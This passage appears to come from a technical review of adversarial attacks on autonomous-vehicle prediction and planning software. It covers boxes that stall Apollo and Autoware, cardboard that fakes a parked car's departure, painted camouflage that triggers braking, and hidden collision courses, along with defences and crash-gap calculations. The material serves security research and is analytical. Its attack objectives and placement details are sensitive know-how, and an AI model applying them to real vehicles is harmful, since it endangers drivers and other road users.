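The map changes that Gibson and colleagues call undetectable are 800 times smaller, with $\epsilon$ at 0.025. In the examples they show, these changes raised ADE from 1.34 m to 4.79 m for Trajectron++ and from 0.10 m to 1.04 m for AgentFormer. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the median increase was about 17% for both predictors. They did not report a planner test with a small map change, so it remains unknown whether one could stop an AV.

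A more believable attack is to set the latest velocity to zero, for example by sending false messages between vehicles. Trajectron++ starts its model of a car's motion from the latest position and velocity, so the forecast then starts from rest. But it's hard to call this a fault in the predictor, because if the data show that the car ahead has stopped, it's reasonable to forecast that it will stay put.

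Closed-loop tests give better evidence that false forecasts cause needless braking. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack on shared sensor data made AVs brake on 9 of 12 clear roads. The AVs lost an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52% of their speed, within a second. That deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The AVs were travelling at only about 22 km/h, so the test does not show what would happen on a fast road.

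### Harmless objects that stop the AV

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, searched planning code for causes of needless stops. Their tool, PlanFuzz, looks for ordinary objects and lawful road users that make an AV stop or abandon a manoeuvre without good reason.

A search like this needs a definition of "no good reason". Wan and colleagues wrote rules that they call planning invariants, each of which combines a driving scenario, limits on the surrounding objects, and what the AV should do if the objects respect those limits. In lane following, for instance, the AV should keep driving if every stationary object is outside the lane, other vehicles stay clear of its path or behind it, and pedestrians are off the road. The search then runs as follows:

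1. Take a moment from a simulated drive and add random objects.
2. Move any object that breaks the limits to the nearest permitted place, such as just outside the lane.
3. Run the planning code and measure how close it came to ordering a stop.
4. Keep the sets of objects that came closest, vary and recombine them, and repeat.

The third step matters because moving a box 10 cm towards the lane may bring the decision much closer to changing without actually changing it. PlanFuzz therefore reads the numbers that the code compares, such as the free width of the lane and the width of the AV. Without this guidance, the search took 4.5 times as long on average. A standard software-testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours, while PlanFuzz needed an average of 46 seconds when started from suitable scenes.

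Wan and colleagues found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the AV permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes, and one caused an emergency stop. The table shows four of the flaws.

| Software | What the attacker does | Rule responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Puts boxes just outside a narrow lane | Keep 0.4 m from stationary objects | Permanent stop |
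| Autoware | Puts boxes farther outside the lane | Keep 1.2 m from obstacles | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Parks two bicycles beside a four-way stop | Anything within 5 m of a lane's centre may be waiting its turn | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Follows the AV closely | Any car within 2.5 m of the next lane's centre counts as being in it | No lane change |

Because of the first flaw, the code can treat an empty lane as blocked. A narrow urban lane is 2.7 m wide. With a box at each edge and a margin of 0.4 m on both sides, 1.9 m remains, which is less than the 2.11 m that Apollo sets as the AV's width.

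A normal car in a normal lane is enough to trigger the lane-change flaw. If lanes are 3.55 m wide and a 2.11 m wide car is centred in the lane behind the AV, the side of the car closest to the next lane is 2.495 m from that lane's centre. This is 5 mm inside the 2.5 m limit, so Apollo treats the next lane as occupied.

Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator with the full driving software. Autoware stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a real car by hand between a cardboard box and a bin, in a 3.5 m lane marked out in a car park, and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware. The planner's output was to stop in every frame.

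These stops don't require an error in a learned predictor. PlanFuzz also rules out perception errors by giving the planner each object's true type, size and position. If a predictor correctly forecasts that a cardboard box will stay where it is, its ADE is zero but the AV still stops, so retraining the predictor can't fix the problem. Displacement error can therefore fail as a measure of driving harm in the opposite direction from the earlier cases, since it can be zero even when the AV fails to drive at all.

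Wan and colleagues attribute one flaw to a probable programming bug and the other eight to overly cautious settings or logic. The cautious settings are harder to fix, because a smaller margin makes the AV more likely to scrape something. The researchers suggest margins that depend on speed. In the narrow lane, a margin of 0.2 m would leave 2.3 m, enough for the AV to creep through. Planners that guard against every predicted future face a similar trade-off between safety and progress.

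The flaws were found in Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and an older version of Autoware. Wan and colleagues confirmed that the Apollo 5.0 flaws were still present in version 6.0, but this does not show whether current software has them.

### When a needless stop causes a crash

An AV stopped on a quiet street mostly wastes people's time. The harm is greater if it blocks a fire station or if drivers use the oncoming lane to pass it. A sudden stop in moving traffic creates a different danger because the driver behind has to react within seconds.

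Real incidents support this distinction. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated both hard braking and stuck vehicles at the robotaxi company Cruise, and closed the investigation with *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). In the hard-braking part, Cruise's vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which involved both a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and an injury. None of the stuck-vehicle cases NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or injury. NHTSA considered the risk from a stuck vehicle to depend heavily on its location and on how visible its hazard lights made it.

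NHTSA also counted 7,632 hard-braking events, but it selected them by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate, so dividing 10 by 7,632 does not give the crash risk of a needless stop. The events also did not involve an attacker, who could force a stop when someone was following closely.

How closely is too closely can be calculated. Suppose both vehicles travel at speed $v$. The AV brakes at $a_1$, and the driver behind responds after $\rho$ seconds and brakes at $a_2$. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) defines this response time as running from the start of the lead vehicle's emergency braking until the following driver notices and reacts. If the follower remains the faster of the two until the AV stops, the gap needed to avoid a crash is

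$$g=v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2a_2}-\frac{v^2}{2a_1}.$$

The first two terms are the follower's stopping distance and the last is the AV's. The table is based on assumed braking rates of 8 m/s² for the AV and 6 m/s² for the follower, and response times of 1 second for an alert driver and 2.5 seconds for a slow one. The longer time is the average that *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) takes from transport guidelines and earlier research.

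| Speed | Gap needed, 1 s response | Gap needed, 2.5 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 9 m | 21 m |
| 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) | 24 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 49 m | 94 m |

A driver following two seconds behind the AV at 17.6 m/s has a gap of 35 m. The alert driver stops with 11 m to spare. The slow driver travels 44 m before braking and then has 10.6 m left, so the car hits the stationary AV at $\sqrt{17.6^2-2\times6\times10.6}\approx13.5$ m/s, or 49 km/h. The same false forecast can therefore cause a serious crash or none, depending on the following driver's attention, which the attacker doesn't control.

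Even if the first follower stops in time, a later one may not. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* explains that each driver's delay adds to the delays of the drivers in front, which makes pile-ups more likely farther back.

Gibson and colleagues' plan would be even more dangerous if a car could carry it out. If the AV stopped instantly, its stopping distance, the last term in the formula, would be zero, and the slow driver would need 70 m instead of 50 m. A simulator that let the AV follow the plan exactly would therefore exaggerate the rear-end risk.

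Gentler braking reduces the gap that the slow driver needs. Chen and colleagues studied OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system with a safety check that blocks commands to brake harder than 3.5 m/s². If the AV braked at that rate from 17.6 m/s, the slow driver would need a gap of only 26 m. But the AV would take 44 m to stop instead of 19 m, which is too far if the hazard is real and close. A planner could reasonably brake gently for a distant or doubtful conflict and brake hard only for one that its sensors confirm.

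### Fallback brakes and safety filters

Many vehicles have an automatic emergency brake that works separately from the planner. It typically brakes when the time to collision falls too low. Because it uses current measurements instead of forecasts, it offers some protection if an attack causes the predictor to miss a real conflict.

That protection depends on where the measurements come from. Chen and colleagues simulated attacks on OpenPilot's camera with the emergency brake switched off, with the brake using the attacked data, and with the brake using a separate, secure source. They concluded that independent sensors were critical. But even a perfectly reliable emergency brake of this kind can only add braking, so it cannot keep the AV moving if a false forecast makes the planner stop.

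Attackers can also target the emergency brake. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted false objects into the data that a simulated brake received. This caused needless emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In the 720 runs without false data, the brake responded only to real hazards.

Ganiuly and colleagues then required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the brake could act, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Most of the false objects that had triggered the brake lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so they were easy to filter out. A similar rule for forecasts would probably do less against a sustained attack. The faked lane change sustained the false forecast for about a second, or ten frames at Apollo's rate of ten positions a second. The rule would also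 delay braking for real hazards. At Apollo's rate, the second and third frames take 0.2 seconds to arrive, during which an AV at 17.6 m/s travels 3.5 m.

Caution worked better against missing objects. When the car ahead was missing from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. A fallback that slowed the AV whenever detections became unstable reduced this to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. An attacker could presumably delay the AV by making detections flicker to trigger this fallback.

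Balancing needless braking against missed braking is difficult even without an attacker. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a last-resort brake in simulated encounters with crossing traffic. The brake activated needlessly in 1.12% of trials that required no braking, but failed to activate in 24.2% of avoidable collisions. Its designers accepted this because they expect the main driving system to handle most crossings, but it may not do so if an attack has corrupted its predictions.

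Collision rates alone can make a fallback look better than it is, because they don't count needless stops. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a monitor that stopped the AV when it estimated high risk cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% in deliberately dangerous simulated scenes. Once triggered, the brake stayed on until the end of the run. A monitor that stopped the AV too readily could also achieve a low collision rate.

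*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that researchers should report how often a robot uses its fallback alongside how often it collides. When a safety filter rejects every available action, it proposes that the robot try four responses in order until one succeeds: stop, back up to the last position with a permitted action, search for a new plan, and call a human operator. Because the design assumes that a safe stop is always possible, an attacker who makes every forward plan look unsafe would make the AV stop immediately. Searching for a new plan first, when there is enough time, would give the AV a chance to keep moving.

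## Cardboard beside a parked car

The boxes that stopped Apollo and Autoware caused no forecasting error, but cardboard can also make an AV brake by corrupting a forecast. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed cardboard around a parked car so that the AV's software predicted the car would drive off. They chose the placement based on how close the false path came to the AV's planned path, rather than on the size of the forecasting error.

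### Aiming at the plan

If a predictor forecasts that a parked car will drive away, the ADE and FDE are large in whichever direction the car is predicted to go. Lou and colleagues argue that this error poses no threat unless the false path meets the AV's planned path. In an early trial with a real car, cardboard placed at random made the predictor forecast that the parked car would move off to the left, out of the AV's way. A brute-force search then found a placement that made the false path cross the AV's, and the planner braked suddenly. That placement stopped working when the AV approached at a higher speed.

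These trials suggested an objective with two parts. The false path should come close to the AV's plan, and it should do so at any speed the AV is likely to drive. Let $L$ be the placement of the objects, $v$ the AV's speed, $\hat y^{v}_t$ the parked car's predicted position at step $t$, and $p^{v}_t$ the AV's planned position at the same moment. The attacker then looks for

$$\min_{L}\ \mathbb E_{v}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{v}_t(L)-p^{v}_t\rVert\right],$$

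where $\mathbb E_v$ is the average over a range of speeds.

Lou and colleagues first state the goal as maximizing "interference", which they suggest measuring by the reciprocal of the average distance. Averaging this reciprocal across speeds can rank placements differently from averaging the distance. Suppose one placement gives distances of 1 m and 9 m at two speeds and another gives 4 m at both. The uneven placement is better by average reciprocal (0.56 against 0.25), but the even one is better by average distance (4 m against 5 m). The search minimizes distance, which suits an attacker who doesn't know how fast the AV will approach.

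Zhang and colleagues' 2022 directional attack required the attacker to inspect each scene and decide which way to push the forecast. Here the formula includes the AV's plan, so the search determines the direction. But $p^{v}_t$ is the plan the AV had before the attack, so the formula omits the planner's reaction, unlike the objectives of later attacks that optimize through the planner.

### From cardboard to a false path

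The attack reaches the predictor through the AV's detection software. Cardboard near the parked car reflects some of the AV's lidar pulses. The software infers a vehicle's outline from such reflections, so it draws the box around the car in slightly the wrong place or at the wrong angle. In Lou and colleagues' tests on 100 nuScenes scenes, the position was mostly wrong by less than 1 m, but the heading was sometimes nearly reversed. The predictor receives these boxes as the car's recent history.

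The most recent box affects the prediction most. Lou and colleagues altered one of the five past states at a time and measured how close the predicted path came to the AV's planned path. Without an attack, the average distance was 6.3 m. Altering the latest state reduced it to 2.7 m for Trajectron++ and 3.9 m for AgentFormer. Altering the oldest state reduced it only to 5.9 m for AgentFormer. Trajectron++ processes the states in order and relies heavily on the latest one, while AgentFormer measures the other states relative to the latest.

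The attackers therefore concentrate on one place on the road, the attack point, where the lidar has the same view of the parked car at any AV speed. Speed still affects the earlier boxes, so the objective averages over speed. Another term in the search penalizes false positions and headings that differ from those cardboard can produce.

An attack that depends on one corrupted box is also short-lived. Once the AV passes the attack point, that box becomes an older and less influential part of the history. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that an AV that brakes at the attack point may resume normal driving a moment later.

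### Three measures and what they leave out

Lou and colleagues score the attack in three ways.

- Average trajectory distance is the quantity in the objective, the mean distance between the parked car's predicted path and the AV's original plan. Lower values favour the attacker.
- Planning-response error is the mean distance between the AV's plans with and without the attack, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lVert p'_t-p_t\rVert$, where $p'_t$ is the plan under attack.
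- Collision rate is the share of cases in which the parked car, moved along its predicted path, would overlap the AV, moved along its original plan, at any step.

The average distance between two cars can be low even if their paths never meet. Suppose one forecast has the parked car pull out and drive alongside the AV, with their centres 3 m apart at all six steps. A second has it cut across the AV's path, at distances of 10, 7, 4, 1, 4 and 7 m. The averages are 3 m and 5.5 m, so minimising the average selects the first forecast. But if the cars are 1.7 m wide, the first forecast keeps them 1.3 m apart throughout, and only the second has them collide, at the fourth step. Lou and colleagues partly correct for this by keeping only false states where the predicted path and the plan overlap.

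Planning-response error measures how the planner reacts, so it is the most informative of the three about driving. But like PKL, it measures only how much the plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous.

The collision rate is easy to misread as a count of crashes. The parked car never moves, so the AV cannot hit it on the predicted path. The rate also uses the AV's plan from before the attack, so it does not depend on how the AV responds. A planner that steers smoothly around the imaginary car would have the same collision rate as one that slams on the brakes. In the AdvDO study, by contrast, a simulated collision required the AV to hit something.

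Counting overlaps with the AV's original plan overstates the danger even when the other vehicle is real. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, searched eight recorded scenes for lawful paths that a vehicle hidden from the AV could take. In six scenes, they found a path that would lead to a collision if the AV kept to its plan. When the AV was allowed to replan, it avoided all six collisions but lost 4 to 15 points out of 100 on a score for progress and comfort. The search was limited, so worse paths may exist.

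### Recorded scenes

The main experiment used 100 nuScenes scenes in which the AV approaches a parked car. The software consisted of a lidar detector, a tracker, Trajectron++ and an MPC planner. Lou and colleagues planned each attack at the recorded speed and tested it at 0.5 to 1.5 times that speed.

The results depended on how many times the attacker could query the AV's software while searching for a placement. With 2,000 queries, the average distance fell to 4.7 m, the planning-response error was 2.2 m, and 63% of the predicted paths crossed the AV's original plan. The last figure appears in the paper's abstract as a "collision rate of up to 63%". With about 100 queries, the planning-response error was 1.5 m and 40% of the predicted paths crossed the plan.

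An average plan change of 2.2 m corresponds to steady braking at about 1.2 m/s², which is gentle. This estimate depends on how far ahead the plan extends, and it assumes six steps of half a second, as in a later study with the same software. Braking steadily at $a$ puts the AV $at^2/2$ behind its original plan after time $t$, a gap that averages $1.9a$ over the six steps. The 2.2 m average includes scenes in which the plan hardly changed, so the AV must have reacted much more strongly in some of the others.

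Lou and colleagues also sorted 400 plans, from the 100 scenes at four speeds each, by the AV's reaction. They classed a plan as sudden braking or acceleration if it differed from the original by more than 2 m lengthwise, and as a lane change if it differed by more than 1 m sideways. They consider all three reactions hazardous, and more than half of the plans showed one of them. Brute-force search produced 12% fewer hazardous plans.

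Those thresholds are low. An AV that brakes at only 0.44 m/s², which a driver can do by easing off the accelerator, falls 2 m behind its original plan after three seconds. The same category also covers an AV that falls 2 m behind within the first second, which takes braking at 4 m/s². As for lane changes, an AV 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m of room on each side, so it could shift sideways by 1 m and still be in its lane. The attack often altered the plan noticeably, but the result does not establish that half of the plans were dangerous.

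The 400 plans also show that planners react to predicted paths that do not cross their own. The attacker had 100 queries here, and at that setting only 40% of predicted paths crossed the plan, yet more than half of the plans changed by at least the threshold. In roughly one case in ten or more, the planner therefore reacted to a path that came near its own without touching it, as expected of an MPC planner that penalizes closeness. The crossing rate is thus higher than the crash rate but lower than the rate at which the attack affects the plan.

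Lou and colleagues do not report ADE under attack alongside these measures, so their case against ADE rests on reasoning and a few examples rather than a comparison of attacks with equal ADE but different effects.

### Trials with a real car

For the physical trials, Lou and colleagues drove a lidar-equipped car past a parked Tesla with cardboard around it. They planned the cardboard's placement from a drive at 5 km/h, then drove past again at 5 and 10 km/h, with the Tesla on the left in one set of trials and on the right in the other. A trial counted as a success if the planning-response error exceeded 1 m.

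| Placement of the cardboard | Side | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the attack | Left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chosen by the attack | Right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chosen by brute-force search | Left | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while random placement failed in all ten of its trials, five on each side. This control rules out the possibility that any cardboard near a parked car would have changed the plan. The AdvDO collision counts had no such control. The attack's advantage over brute-force search is less certain. On the left side, the only one where both were tried, the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials and brute force in six, a gap that could be due to chance.

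In these trials, Lou and colleagues recorded lidar and position data during each drive and then fed them to the driving software, which produced a plan, so the attack never made the car itself brake. The data came from real sensors and included the small variations in speed and position that occur between runs. However, the trials don't show what would have happened after the first second of braking, when the lidar would have had a different view and the software would have replanned.

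The physical danger at these speeds would also have been small. A car at 10 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 0.6 m, and a driver behind it at the same speed would have little trouble stopping too. A plan change of 1 m is still considerable for a car at 5 km/h, since even an instant stop would change a three-second plan by only 2.4 m on average. The trials don't show whether the attack works at 50 km/h, where a needless stop matters far more. The dataset tests included faster driving, but with simulated cardboard.

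The attack succeeded less often when the AV or the cardboard was slightly out of position. It succeeded in five of ten trials when the AV drove 1 m to the left or right of its expected path. Moving the cardboard by 10 cm reduced the successes on the left side to three of five, and moving it by 30 cm reduced them to one. An attacker can measure where to put the cardboard but can't control the AV's position in its lane.

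### Other predictors, other sensors and defences

Lou and colleagues tested whether an attacker must know the AV's predictor by designing placements against Trajectron++ and using them on AgentFormer. At most 31% of the predicted paths then crossed the AV's plan, compared with 63% when the attacker knew the predictor. The comparison is uneven because the transferred attack had 500 queries and the other had 2,000. The attacker still needed to know the detector.

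In all of these tests, the software detected vehicles by lidar alone. Many AVs combine lidar with cameras, and cardboard beside a parked car would not change the car's camera image much. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, that errors from this type of attack reach the planner only in certain scenes and only if lidar outweighs the other sensors when the software combines their data. Lou's team suggested designing objects that mislead both lidar and cameras, but did not test any.

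The false headings offer a way to detect the attack, because a car cannot turn on the spot. For a car with wheelbase $L_w$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$, moving at speed $v$, the largest possible change in heading during a time $\Delta t$ is

$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}.$$

Lou and colleagues flagged a scene if the heading changed faster than this in at least two frames, and replaced the suspicious states with ones calculated from the car's earlier motion. This defense caught 178 of 400 attacks. It cut the crossing rate from 40% to 25% and the planning-response error from 1.51 m to 1.15 m.

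A parked car has a speed of zero, so the formula should allow it no change in heading. The check probably misses many attacks because the false boxes also create a false speed. If the box jumps 1 m in half a second, the car appears to move at 2 m/s. With the study's wheelbase of 2.5 m and steering angle of 1 radian, the formula then allows a turn of 36°. Most cars can't steer anywhere near 1 radian (57°), so a stricter limit might catch more attacks. It might also flag more ordinary detection errors, and the study reports no false-alarm rate even for the lenient limit.

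Running the detector five times with random parts of its network switched off reduced crossings further, from 40% to 18%, but the extra computation may be too slow for real driving. Retraining the predictor on the attacks reduced them only to 35%. PercepGuard, a published method for detecting inconsistent boxes, flagged 4 of the 400 attacks. It looks for objects whose boxes don't behave as expected for their assigned type, and a parked car whose box shifts by less than a metre still looks like a car.

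### Keeping the false path alive for longer

In 2025, Yu and colleagues tried to make the attack last longer by applying the same objective, the distance between the predicted path and the AV's plan, at five consecutive moments. For each moment, they calculated the false state that would bring the predicted path closest to the plan. They then searched for one placement of objects that would produce roughly that sequence of false states as the AV approached. They tested the attack on 50 nuScenes scenes with the same detector, tracker, predictor and planner, and reran the single-moment attack for comparison. They did not run a physical trial.

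| Steps before the attack point | Crossings, single-moment attack | Plan change, single-moment attack | Crossings, five-moment attack | Plan change, five-moment attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 1.08 m | 38% | 2.33 m |
| 2 | 10% | 1.41 m | 58% | 4.05 m |
| 1 | 24% | 3.76 m | 52% | 2.98 m |
| 0 | 42% | 1.19 m | 64% | 2.39 m |
| Average | 26% | 1.86 m | 53% | 2.94 m |

On average, the longer attack doubled the crossing rate and increased the plan change by more than half. It was also far less sensitive to the AV's exact position. Yu and colleagues report in their supplement that when the AV was 1 m away from the attack point, the plan change fell to 0.13 m for the single-moment attack but only to 1.70 m for the longer one. In Lou's physical trials, however, the single-moment attack still worked half the time when the AV was 1 m to one side, so the rerun may overstate how sensitive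 that attack is to position.

In the table, a higher crossing rate doesn't always come with a larger plan change. One step before the attack point, the single-moment attack caused crossings in only 24% of scenes but produced its largest plan change, 3.76 m. At the attack point, crossings rose to 42% while the plan change dropped to 1.19 m. The plan change is an average over 50 scenes, so a few very large changes may account for the peak.

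The objective is also an imperfect proxy for the crossing rate. Yu and colleagues varied how many candidate placements their search improved in parallel. As the number rose from 10 to 15 to 20, the average distance fell from 6.44 m to 6.14 m to 5.82 m, as it should with a more thorough search, but the crossing rate went from 64% to 44% to 68%. Each scene counts for two percentage points, so chance probably explains a good deal of this variation, and small differences between attacks in these studies mean little.

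When used on AgentFormer instead of Trajectron++, the longer attack no longer caused more crossings than the single-moment attack (26% against 28%). It still changed the plan slightly more, by 1.71 m against 1.44 m. Perhaps a sequence of false states that closely suits one predictor is harder to transfer to another.

Yu and colleagues show that the forecasts would stay wrong for several planning cycles, or 1.5 seconds if the steps are half a second apart. However, they kept the AV at its recorded speed. Even if it planned to brake three steps before the attack point, it arrived at the next step as if it hadn't. The experiment therefore tests four separate plans, none of which affects the next. A real AV that started to brake would see the parked car from positions that aren't in the recording, and the false path might fade or persist.

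### A painted car that seems to cut in

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked camera-based software with a fixed pattern on a vehicle's body. As the AV moves relative to that vehicle, its viewing angle on the pattern changes, and the detected box drifts a little farther in each frame. The tracker and predictor treat this drift as the start of a manoeuvre into the AV's path.

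Instead of minimizing a distance, the attack starts by asking which false motion would disturb the plan most. Ju and colleagues try a set of directions $u$ and step sizes $s$, generate the false forecast $\Gamma(u,s)$ that each would lead to, and select

$$(u^*,s^*)=\arg\max_{u,\,s}\ E_{\text{plan}}\big(\Gamma(u,s)\big),$$

where $E_{\text{plan}}$ is the resulting planning error. They average the chosen motions over a group of similar scenes and then optimize one pattern to make the detected box move that way over three frames. The planner thus helps to choose the target but has no part in the optimization of the pattern, which works on the detector alone.

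| Study | What the attacker optimizes | Duration | Driving outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Distance from predicted path to plan, averaged over AV speeds | 1 frame | Plan change; predicted crossings | 2.2 m; 63% |
| Yu and colleagues | The same distance at each of several moments | 5 frames | Plan change; predicted crossings | 2.4 m; 64% |
| Ju and colleagues | False motion with the largest planning error | 3 frames | Braking of at least 3.0 m/s² | 55% and 62% of scenes |

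The percentages in the last column are not comparable, because a predicted crossing is an event in a forecast and braking is a decision by the planner. The camouflage study's success criterion is better in this respect because it is a physical quantity with a stated threshold and is clearly not a crash count.

The 55% and 62% are averages for two combinations of tracker, predictor and planner, each tested with three detectors. For these tests, Ju and colleagues optimized each pattern on four-fifths of the scenes in a category and tested it on the rest. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% is weaker evidence, because it represents seven successes in eight scenes with a van, and the pattern was tested on the same scenes it had been optimized for.

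All the scenes favoured the attack to some degree. Ju and colleagues selected scenes in which the other vehicle was close to the AV's future path, and preferred those in which the viewing angle changed a lot. Lou and Yu selected scenes with a suitable parked car. None of the three success rates is an estimate of how often such an object would affect passing AVs on an ordinary street.

The camouflage study also gives no braking rate for the same scenes without the pattern. In a side experiment, Ju and colleagues removed the part of the objective that moves the box. The final shift was then only 0.12 m, but the AV still braked hard in 16% and 23% of scenes with the two combinations, compared with 58% and 65% for the full attack. Some of that braking may have happened without any attack. The weakened pattern still disturbed the detector somewhat, so these figures are not a true baseline, but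 they suggest that the attack caused most of the braking.

Steady motion appears to matter too, probably because a box that jumps about does not look like a car changing lanes. Without the term that makes the box move in even steps, the final shift fell by a quarter, from 0.68 m to 0.51 m, but the braking rate with one of the two combinations fell by more than half, from 58% to 27%.

Here too, the size of the forecasting error did not reliably predict hard braking. In scenes with an SUV, the attack changed the forecast by an average of 2.08 m when the AV used one detector and 3.19 m with another, but the AV braked hard in 53% of scenes with either detector. In scenes with a sedan, larger changes did go with more braking, so the two are weakly related.

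Ju and colleagues tested the pattern only by rendering it into nuScenes images, so it is still unclear how lighting, dirt and the limits of printing would affect it. An attacker would also need to know the detector, because patterns designed against one detector moved the box by at most 0.13 m in the last frame when used on another, about as little as the weakened pattern did.

Braking at 3.0 m/s² is not an emergency stop either. If an AV travelling at 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) braked to a stop at that rate, the slow driver from the earlier rear-end example, who takes 2.5 seconds to react, would need a gap of 19 m to avoid hitting it, or about one second of driving. The strongest braking in each scene averaged 3.4 m/s² with one combination and 4.5 m/s² with the other. At the higher rate, the same driver would need 35 m, the full two-second following distance.

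## Hiding a real conflict from the predictor

The cardboard and camouflage attacks make an AV react to a manoeuvre that never happens. An attacker can instead drive into the AV's path while the forecast still looks safe. In Zhang and colleagues' hidden lane change, the AV detected the manoeuvre 2.5 seconds late. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method, the false negative collision attack. It put the adversarial vehicle on a collision course in over 70% of cases, but their test cannot show how many of those collisions an AV with a correct forecast would have avoided.

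### Steering a forecast to a chosen path

Part of the method comes from an earlier attack. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker draw the forecast they want the AV to make and then search for a past path that produces it:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\lVert \hat y_t(x+\Delta)-Y_t\rVert\quad\text{with } x+\Delta \text{ within physical limits.}$$

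Here $x$ is the normal past path, $\Delta$ the change to it, $\hat y_t$ the forecast position, $Y_t$ the position the attacker wants, and $w_t$ a weight. Later positions get more weight because the attacker often cares more about where the forecast path ends than how it gets there. In one of the paper's examples, a drone flies towards a restricted site while a guard drone's predictor forecasts that it is heading away.

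Tan and colleagues attacked GRIP++ and Trajectron++ in 100 scenarios each from Apolloscape and nuScenes, using the same limits on motion as Zhang and colleagues. The targets were on average 0.9 to 2.7 m from the vehicle's true future path, depending on the predictor and dataset. The attack brought the forecasts within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the targets. It could not reach a target that required a much higher speed unless the researchers relaxed the physical limits. Each path took between 13 seconds and almost three minutes to compute, so an attacker would probably have to prepare paths in advance.

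This precision may not carry over to other tests. Without an attack, the predictors' average errors were 0.01 to 0.45 m, while Zhang and colleagues measured 1.3 to 5.5 m for the same predictors and datasets. The scenarios or the scoring must have differed considerably.

The formula also leaves out where the adversarial vehicle goes next. This omission doesn't matter for a false conflict, because the vehicle can keep driving normally. In a missed conflict, the vehicle's real path endangers the AV, so the attacker has to plan that path too.

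### A collision course with a harmless forecast

Schumann and colleagues' objective has one term for the real path and one for the forecast. Written for a single forecast, the attacker minimizes

$$\min_{t}\lVert q_t-p_t\rVert+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y'_t-\hat y_t\rVert ,$$

where $q_t$ is the adversarial vehicle's real future position on its altered path and $p_t$ is the AV's recorded position. The forecast from the altered past is $\hat y'_t$, and $\hat y_t$ is the forecast from the normal past.

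The first term is small if the two vehicles meet at any single moment. This avoids a weakness of Lou and colleagues' average distance, which can favour a path that runs alongside the AV without touching it. The second term keeps the forecast close to what the predictor would have output for normal driving. In a master's thesis that was an earlier version of the work, Hagenus (2024) explains that the comparison is with the normal forecast rather than the vehicle's original future because predictors make errors even without an attack, and the attacker should not have to correct them.

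The attack has to control future motion for two reasons. First, as described earlier, altering the past can make the original manoeuvre impossible. Second, and specific to this attack, the future path has to cause the collision, so it must start from the position, heading and speed at which the altered past ends, and a car must be able to drive it.

Schumann and colleagues therefore extend the motion model of Cao and colleagues, which works with acceleration and curvature, to the future path as well as the past. The attack has three kinds of limit:

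- Acceleration may differ from the original by up to 2 m/s² and must stay within the range found in the dataset.
- Curvature may change by up to 0.05 per metre and may not exceed 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a turn with a 5 m radius.
- A penalty of $-\ln(0.9-d)$ grows without limit as the deviation $d$ approaches 0.9 m. That is the room on each side of a 1.7 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane.

For the past, $d$ is usually the distance from the vehicle's original position at the same moment. For the future, it is the distance from the nearest point on the original path, so the vehicle can run early or late but can't drift far sideways. However, the published results for the false negative attack were obtained without this limit on the future, so the collision paths are drivable but may not follow the original turn closely.

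### Seven centimetres and a 72% collision rate

The test used Trajectron++ and 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, the driving-simulator dataset. In each, a human driver turns left in front of or behind an oncoming AV, which drives straight at constant speed. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of history and made 100 forecasts of the next 1.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues started the forecasts at the last moment when the AV could still stop before the intersection, because a wrong forecast would be most dangerous then.

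They compared their method with two that move the vehicle's past positions directly, including Zhang and colleagues' original search. They also introduced a measure, the share of altered real paths on which the adversarial vehicle would overlap the AV.

| Attack method | ADE | Forecasts that hit the AV | Real paths that hit the AV | Largest change to past position | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
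| No attack | 0.12 m | 1.5% | not reported | none | 0.5 m/s² |
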